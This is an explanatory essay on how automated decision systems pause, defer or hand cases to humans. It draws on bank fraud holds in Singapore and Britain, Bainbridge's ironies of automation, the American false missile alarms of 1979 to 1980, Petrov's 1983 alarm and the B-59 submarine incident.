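# Pauses, uncertainty and human review in automated decision systems

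## What it means to pause, defer or ask a human

An automated decision system is one whose output decides a case or action, or strongly shapes a person's decision on it. Examples include missile-warning computers, software that reads mammograms, driverless taxis, benefit calculators and AI coding agents. A fixed rule with no machine learning also counts. Because these systems make mistakes, their builders have long designed them to pause, report how uncertain they are, or pass the case to a person. European law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Whether the person catches a mistake depends on what they can see, how long they have and what happens if they do nothing. Arrangements called "human review" differ widely in all three.

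### One payment, four designs

Suppose a bank customer in Singapore logs in properly and confirms a payment of S$40,000 from an account holding S$60,000. It may still be a scam. Gan Kim Yong, chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), told parliament in a *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that victims made or authorised the transfers themselves in 79% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025. He added that a substantial number of the payments that banks flag prove legitimate. A customer buying a car and a customer being defrauded can therefore look much the same to the bank, which can handle such payments in four ways.

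The software can act alone. It pays or blocks within moments, and any mistake takes effect. If the money goes to a fraudster, the bank can try to recall it, but the fraudster may already have moved it through many accounts. If the software blocks an honest payment, the customer may miss a deadline. For most payments, people would still want the software to act alone, because the alternative is a delay on every purchase.

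Alternatively, the bank can hold the payment for a fixed time. Seven major retail banks in Singapore adopted this design in October 2025, as described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital payment would bring withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours. The S$40,000 transfer would take out two-thirds of the balance, so the rule applies. The bank notifies the customer, who can cancel. If the customer does nothing, the payment goes through after 24 hours.

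The association calls the hold a "cognitive break" for the victim. Nobody at the bank needs to review the case or learn anything new about it, so the scheme depends on the customer reconsidering before the day is over. The trigger is a fraction of the balance rather than a measure of doubt. The association's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explain that the floor is S$50,000 because a lower one could raise too many false alerts.

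A bank could also have its software report a confidence, such as an 80% chance of fraud. The number is useful only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of every 100 payments scored at 80%, about 80 should turn out to be fraud. But calibration alone is not enough. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, software that gives every payment a 0.1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bank find the fraud.

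A score does not stop a payment by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism for handing over the decision. One such mechanism is abstention, in which the system gives no answer because it is too unsure. Deferral is a form of abstention in which the system passes the case to a named person or other decision-maker.

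Britain's rules for suspicious payments come close to deferral because they let a bank delay a payment to gather more information. Since October 2024, a UK bank may hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order if, by the end of the first of those days, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that the bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others who might know more, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once the bank has established that it should pay, it must do so without waiting for the four days to end. The FCA considers an unusual payment a reason to make enquiries, but not yet a suspicious payment.

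The delay is also meant to "break the spell" that a fraudster has cast over the victim, as the UK government put it when it proposed the law in *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. Firms worried that a customer who trusts the fraudster could respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. The Financial Conduct Authority answered that nothing in the rule stops a bank from trying to talk the customer out of the payment.

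These schemes give people different roles. With a human in the loop, the system can't act until a person approves. A delayed British payment is roughly in that position until the deadline, when the bank has to pay or refuse. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as the Singaporean customer can during the 24 hours. Some writers use the terms more loosely. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, for example, uses "human in the loop" for any person placed between a machine and its effects. The stricter sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes systems that hold a payment when the person is absent from systems that send it anyway.

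A system's fallback state is what it does while it waits for an answer or when it cannot continue. For a payment, this is simple: the money stays in the account and earns interest, though the customer cannot spend it. The delay can still cost the customer money, and UK banks must cover any resulting interest and late fees, but not a missed investment.

Other systems cannot stop without causing harm. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) sorted industrial processes on this basis. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot be switched off, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. Where a failure unfolds in seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge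 advises against building the plant.

### Three jobs for the person

People who call for a human check often don't specify the human's role. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists a range of roles, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and being accountable for it. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three roles.

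One purpose of human review is to correct technical errors. For example, Singapore's rule can hold a transfer even when a customer is moving savings to their own account at another bank, because the sending bank cannot see who owns the receiving account. Ownership is a matter of fact, so a reviewer who establishes it can correct the decision.

Another reason to ask a human is to apply a moral judgement. Suppose the software has classified a payment correctly, the bank is nearly certain that the payee is a fraudster, and the customer has been told this and still wants to pay. Even a perfectly calibrated score would not settle how far a bank may go in stopping adults from spending their own money.

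The remaining job for the human is to take responsibility. Someone has to answer for the outcome, explain it to the customer and compensate for any loss, and a person can do that without improving the decision.

A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and fail at another, for example by catching every misclassified payment while applying an unfair policy. The EDPS describes a European Commission study in which human involvement did not supply the moral judgement people often expect from it. In the study, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from a fair AI system and some from an unfair one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

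People can also be held responsible for systems they have little control over. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame much as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most critical failure of badly designed oversight, in which people are given responsibility without the power to prevent harm and everyone else gets an illusion of control.

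### What a reviewer needs in order to change an outcome

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer or milder, and they distinguish three levels of ambition. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next level, the person spots bad outputs and overrides them. At the most demanding level, the person and machine together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs as they are. At every level, the reviewer must be able to change what happens.

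The reviewer needs information that is independent of the machine. Someone who sees only the fraud score and the data behind it can do little except agree. People also tend to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. This is called automation bias, and researchers have found it in experiments even among experienced specialists. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when a clerk blocks an honest payment because the software flagged it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect still automated if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

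A reviewer who phones the customer or the recipient's bank can learn facts that the software never had. Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the machine's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Two reviewers can also judge the same case without knowing each other's decision.

A reviewer also needs time. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who receives an unfamiliar case and has only seconds to decide has no such preparation. A high volume of cases leaves less time for each one and also leads to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many routine actions.

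A human reviewer needs competence, since a person with no training in radiology cannot usefully overrule software that reads scans. The reviewer also needs authority, which is easier to fake because it can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using that power.

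Reviewers must also not be worse off for overriding the system. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, could in theory override a notice, but they had targets that put the number of notices ahead of accuracy. Even without targets, a reviewer may fear overruling a machine that turns out to be right.

A shortfall in any of these steps weakens the whole check, because their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 90% of scams, reviewers recognise 70% of the flagged ones, and they have the time and authority to stop 80% of those they recognise. The check then stops 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 of the scams, or about 50%, and reviewers with perfect judgement would raise that only to 72%. This calculation leaves out the honest payments that reviewers wrongly stop. The check's dependence on every step is a good reason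 to follow Crootof and colleagues, who want policymakers to regulate the combined system of human and machine instead of carelessly placing a person inside it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Better automation tends to worsen the conditions for good human review, as Bainbridge argued in 1983 about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an "arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automating the routine work therefore leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them.

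An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so after a long spell of monitoring, a former expert may handle the plant like a novice. But an operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn a process mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

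Monitoring is also difficult. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process.

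If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, so the operator monitoring it can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the work.

Bainbridge's paper proposes modest remedies: some hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and machines whose failures are obvious. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they rarely need a human. Bainbridge advised against faking computer failures to keep operators alert, since operators would stop trusting the system. Security screening avoids this problem by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images, which tests the screener without simulating a fault in the machine.

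It is less clear how much of this applies to a fraud desk. Bainbridge's operator watches for hours while nothing happens and may then have minutes to act. A fraud reviewer handles flagged payments all day, and Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms give people plenty of practice. But the reviewer might lose contact with ordinary payments, and with it a sense of what an odd one looks like. Bainbridge also relied on other people's studies rather than testing the paper's claims directly. Still, Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is a strong argument for building in a pause.

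### Questions to put to any safeguard

The same five questions apply to a bank, a missile-warning centre and a coding agent.

- What triggered the check? A case that triggers nothing gets no review, however good the reviewer.
- What could the person see, and did any of it come from somewhere other than the machine?
- How long did they have, counting from the moment they understood that there was something to decide?
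- What happened by default, if they did nothing?
- What does the outcome show?

The Association of Banks in Singapore reports that the major banks' security measures averted S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. The 24-hour hold on drained accounts began in October, so this figure does not show whether the hold works. To judge that, one would need to know how many customers cancelled, how many of the cancelled payments were scams, and how many victims waited out the 24 hours and lost their money anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority tells British banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, and whether the payment eventually went through, which would provide some of this information.

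## The false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

People who check missile warnings are under more pressure than those who review banking decisions, because they have only minutes and a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic. Between November 1979 and September 1983, warning computers in the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly and falsely reported nuclear attacks. Neither country launched a missile in response. Popular accounts credit the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov with overruling the computer in 1983. Declassified records of the American cases describe a more routine process, in which officers compared a computer's display with the sensors that should have agreed with it.

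### How the American system checked a warning

The American system relied on infrared satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and on ground radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, whatever causes a false reading in one kind of sensor should not cause one in the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

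Four command posts watched for an attack. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, received all the sensor data. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon, to the Pentagon's backup post in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. Those three also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could see NORAD's conclusion alongside some of the evidence for it.

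When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference. The lowest level, a missile display conference, involved the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but by October 1980 nobody had convened one.

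These conferences built a pause into the procedure. The software could raise an alarm, but only people could order a response, including a missile launch. The pause had to be short because a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could take less.

The officers were used to false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Only four cases in those 18 months escalated to a threat assessment conference. The White House military aide Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that, in one of them, one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

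### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a massive Soviet attack got onto NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the software was running on NORAD's computers as part of a test and crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

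Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack would not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected no missiles or launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and the officers dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

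By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president. What the nuclear forces did is less clear. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Although Brown had a motive to reassure the president, his memo is the better evidence because it was secret, dates from the same month and made a claim that Carter could check.

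The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. As Robert Gates, a former White House official, retold it, Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted long enough for three calls.

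NORAD had seen the danger of testing software on its live system and had asked for a separate test computer. The request was refused for lack of funds, but NORAD got the computer after the alarm.

### June 1980: random twos

On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The timings below come from Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, 1980, *False Missile Alert*) and a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*).

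| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Strategic Air Command's count jumps from 2 missiles to 200 |
| 2 | Its bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| About 24 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
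| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed between posts. The officers also had good reason to doubt a display that at one point showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

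Yet the alert took longer to end than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive. One reason is that the false data never appeared on NORAD's own screen, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. The procedure also prolonged the alert. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. But such a conference triggered precautions, so the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

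By default, Strategic Air Command's duty officer sent crews to their aircraft on any indication of an attack, even an ambiguous one, because bombers still on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps to send the bombers to attack. But the other side may notice such precautions. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, and a US defense official would not rule it out.

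Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos. This explains the counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles, but it does not obviously explain the 9,000 shown at the backup post in a brief earlier incident on 28 May, or the 6 shown on the Pentagon's display on 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

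The alarm of 6 June came while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before to try to reproduce the error. Engineers had added software to catch a repeat, but it didn't work. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again, even though the system was already known to produce false numbers, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. This time the Pentagon held only a missile display conference. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference, the more serious level, for that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, reports that the alarm didn't reach that level.

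NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, added error-checking codes and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. The command posts also kept a voice line open. According to Budura's talking paper, Strategic Air Command would now wait for NORAD to report medium or high confidence, or for data directly from the sensors, before it raised its alert and started engines.

### What one alarm is worth

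Officers were right to distrust a single alarm, even from a good sensor, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and also gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. If it sounds tonight, the probability of an attack is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0001

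or about 1 in 10,000. Almost every alarm is false because there are so many more quiet nights than attacks. The real system was noisier than this invented one, since 78 possible threats in 1979 is more than one a week.

If a second sensor with the same error rates but a different way of detecting missiles also sounds, the probability of an attack rises to about 1 in 100, because each alarm multiplies the odds by 99. Two independent alarms are far stronger evidence than one, but an attack is still unlikely. If the second sensor is in a position to detect any missiles but stays silent, its silence divides the odds by 99, which exactly cancels the first alarm.

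The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 1,000. One alarm would then raise it to about 9%, and a second to about 91%. In a quiet year, the same two alarms should still leave the officer sceptical.

Multiplying the evidence from several sensors works only if the sensors err independently. In November 1979, screens at several command posts showed the same attack, but all the warnings came from one computer at NORAD, so they counted as a single piece of evidence. The direct lines from the satellites and radars bypassed that computer and so provided an independent check.

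Even independent sensors can mislead if a real launch coincides with a false alarm. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. If such a test had coincided with NORAD's simulated attack, the sensors would have detected real missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this possibility when he criticised officials who found the alarms reassuring. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape distracted them from flaws in the command system's design.

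### Petrov's night at Serpukhov-15

The Soviet alarm came soon after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the warning bunker, south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Tensions were high that month because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

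The bunker, Serpukhov-15, controlled the Oko satellites, which watched for missile launches. Oko reported one American missile and then four more. Investigators later concluded that the system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches because of a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits. By the logic of the base-rate example, the five reports were closer to one alarm than to five because they shared a cause.

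Petrov could see the computer's conclusion on flashing consoles and electronic maps. Oko's designers were proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the signals. Soviet ground radars offered an independent check, but they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so for the first few minutes a lack of radar detections was not evidence against an attack.

Petrov's job was to monitor the satellites and report warnings to his superiors. He was not responsible for launching missiles or deciding whether the warning left the bunker. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), which quotes Petrov, explains that a report of five missiles had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters. Petrov could still tell the staff there how to interpret it. By his own account, he phoned to report a false alarm, though some retellings say he waited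 silently for confirmation.

Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the warning as false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the main one was that an American first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, not just five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. In other interviews, he said that the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast, that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and that he was never sure. He gave these accounts years afterwards and may have thought of some of the reasons only after the event.

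Petrov's argument from the number of missiles is good. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while false alarms usually look like that. A five-missile alarm is then about as likely on a quiet night as during an attack, so it is hardly evidence of an attack. But the argument depends on Petrov having been right about American war plans.

Yuri Votintsev, the general who first heard Petrov's report and made the incident public in the 1990s, confirmed the main facts and said that Petrov's "correct actions" had been "duly noted". Petrov remembered being promised a reward and then reprimanded for failing to fill in the log. He received no reward, and he believed this was because honouring him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

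Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that war would have followed if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. Above Petrov's bunker were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that staff at one of them would have recognised the error. If they had not, the General Staff and the political leadership could have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. Even then, Podvig says, the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles until nuclear weapons exploded on its territory, because its plans called for absorbing an attack before answering it. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations also said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source of data.

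Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater. He believed that the Soviets expected an attack and had set up their system to retaliate quickly, and that leaders told of incoming missiles would have had only a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig is more specific about the steps between an alarm and a launch, so his account is more persuasive on whether the alarm alone could have started a war. But he describes the required procedure, which frightened leaders might not have followed. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the warning.

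### Doubt and procedure

Procedure was mostly responsible for correcting the American false alarms. Officers could check the computer's warning against independent observations of the sky, and the conferences gave them time to do so. They still had to notice the contradiction and trust it, but this required competence more than courage. In June 1980, the procedure kept crews on alert and put an aircraft in the air even after the officers had stopped believing the warning.

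Petrov had to rely more on his own judgement, because he had no second sensor to consult in the first minutes. Procedure still allowed him to use it, since his job was to report and other people would decide. Historians dispute how often such judgements have averted nuclear war, including whether one did so aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962. The evidence from Serpukhov-15 supports the narrower claim that Petrov correctly assessed the computer's warning as false, and that there were probably other safeguards besides him.

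Petrov, an engineer, believed that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have followed instructions and reported an attack. If he was right, recognizing the false alarm depended on who was on shift that night. The American check would have worked for almost any officer who looked at both displays. The Soviet Union later added a similar safeguard by checking Oko's reports against a satellite in a different orbit.

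## Whether human restraint has prevented nuclear war

Two stories about individual officers carry much of the popular case that human restraint has saved the world from nuclear war. One is Stanislav Petrov's report of a false alarm in 1983. The other concerns Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer aboard the submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. People who cite these stories are usually making an argument with three premises:

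1. A warning or an order pointed towards the use of nuclear weapons.
2. Someone who could have gone along with it declined.
3. Nuclear war was likely if that person had complied.

An incident supports the argument only if all three premises are true of it. Petrov did receive a warning and decline to endorse it, but it is doubtful that endorsing it would have led to war, because several higher command centres could still have caught the mistake. Surviving accounts of the B-59 incident disagree about whether the captain even gave an order.

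### What happened aboard B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the think tank Chatham House, says that each boat carried three nuclear torpedoes. The National Security Archive says each carried one, which is more likely to be right because a Soviet planning report from September 1962 provided for one per boat.

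Arkhipov, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, the text of a 1997 talk in Moscow, recalled that by late October temperatures were 50°C in the compartments and up to 65°C near the engines, drinking water was short and sailors were fainting. Radio contact with headquarters was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American public broadcasts. American ships hunting the submarines set off practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but according to Lewis and colleagues, nobody told the submarine commanders.

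B-59's batteries had run down, so it surfaced on the evening of 27 October, surrounded by American ships. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired their cannon.

At some point that day, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, may have called for the nuclear torpedo. He had died by the time of the 1997 conference, so the story depends on other people, mainly Arkhipov in his talk, Vadim Orlov and Ryurik Ketov. Orlov ran B-59's radio-intercept unit, and *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed his recollections. Ketov commanded one of the other submarines and gave his version to a National Security Archive historian in 2012.

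| Witness | Where he was | What he described | Arkhipov's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59, but not on the conning tower | Before surfacing, Savitsky shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all", then mastered his anger | Savitsky consulted him and the deputy political officer, then decided to surface |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing, Savitsky thought that war had begun and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway | He saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him |
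| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Searchlights blinded the captain, who could not give any orders; then it became clear that the plane was firing past the boat | He does not mention his own part, or any nuclear torpedo |

Orlov and Ketov put the danger at different moments, one under water and one on the surface, and both could have happened. Neither man describes the scene common in popular retellings, in which two officers vote to launch and Arkhipov alone refuses. That version draws on a claim, which Lewis and colleagues repeat, that a launch from B-59 needed the consent of three senior officers. An essay published by George Mason University even gives a time for Savitsky's order to load and prepare the torpedo, 5 p.m. in Washington, and calls luck the "indispensable ingredient" in the crisis ending peacefully. In Ketov's account, the order never reached the officer in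 charge of the torpedo.

Arkhipov's silence is hard to interpret. He was furious with the newspaper that had broken the story in 1995, and called its article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive to leave things out. He did ask his audience why the submarine had not used its weapons, and answered that the searchlights had left the captain unable to give any orders, and that by the time he could see again, the plane was clearly firing past the boat. Otherwise, Arkhipov said, the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water nobody would have wondered whether the plane was shooting at the boat or around it. The National Security Archive takes this as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo. It also takes the commanders' draft report of December 1962, which mentions no incident on B-59,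 as a sign that they meant to keep it secret. They may have, but the report would also have left it out if little had happened.

Savitsky probably talked about firing the torpedo, in anger or in panic, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. Two other officers from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky called for it, though neither saw the exchange on the conning tower. The evidence that the crew came close to carrying out an order to fire is much weaker. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes that in some accounts Arkhipov refused to permit a launch, while in others the submarine was never close to one.

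Even an order to prepare a weapon may not show an intention to fire it. Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, also had torpedoes readied that month. According to Lewis and colleagues, he did this mainly because he feared the political officer on board would report him for reluctance. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions on the boats might have led commanders, more than once, to consider using nuclear weapons, and that American forces didn't know about this threat.

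The claim that war would have followed is stronger for B-59 than for Petrov's bunker, because a torpedo would have gone straight to its target. A nuclear explosion among American warships at the height of the crisis would have put President Kennedy under great pressure to respond. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) reports that Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even", but questions whether the danger was that serious. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out, and nobody knows whether they could have contained a nuclear exchange at sea.

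### Chatham House against Tertrais

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, including B-59, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov's. They used declassified documents, testimony and interviews, which they cross-checked as far as official secrecy allowed. They concluded that the world has been lucky, and that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", have several times "saved the day".

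The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 episodes: 25 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. (One online abstract counts the 12 in addition to the 37.) He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin is similarly sceptical. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

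Both sides think that people mostly behaved well, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree about what would have happened if someone had behaved badly. Lewis and colleagues treat good judgement as a safeguard that happened not to fail, while Tertrais treats it as how these systems normally work.

The Chatham House list is a sensible way to study judgement, but it can't show how often judgement was decisive, because Chatham House chose the cases out of an interest in how prudent judgement had prevented nuclear use. It left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, on the grounds that calculated hedging drove the crisis rather than misperception.

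Some of the 13 cases also involve no refusal of an order. On 27 October 1962, the American pilot Charles Maultsby lost his way near the North Pole and flew a U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him until they had to refuel. The United States sent two fighters to escort him home. Because of the Cuban missile crisis, they carried nuclear-tipped missiles that a lone pilot could fire by pushing a few buttons. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to safety. Much depended on the two fighter pilots' discipline, but nobody declined an order. On the same day, restraint came from the person giving the orders when the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, insisted that any military preparations be unobtrusive. He had earlier remarked that mobilisation had sometimes caused war.

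Tertrais's approach has a different weakness, because calm outcomes are weak evidence of prudence. Someone who takes a reckless chance and gets away with it can look careful afterwards. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents, more than either of the other studies, and declined to rate how close any of them came to war because the experts disagree. That decision seems right on the present evidence.

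### Why a survivors' record cannot settle the odds

None of the incidents on either list ended in nuclear war. This would be true whatever the odds had been, because lists of close calls exclude any that did. So restraint in every listed case does not mean that people reliably hold back.

The record does rule out the most extreme views. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 13 Chatham House incidents had the same chance p of ending in nuclear war, independently of the others. The probability of getting through all of them is

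(1 − p)^13

If each incident had a 50% chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 1 in 8,000. With a 20% risk per incident, that chance rises to about 5%. With a 5% risk it is 51%, and with a 1% risk it is 88%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence about whether the risk per incident was 1% or 5%.

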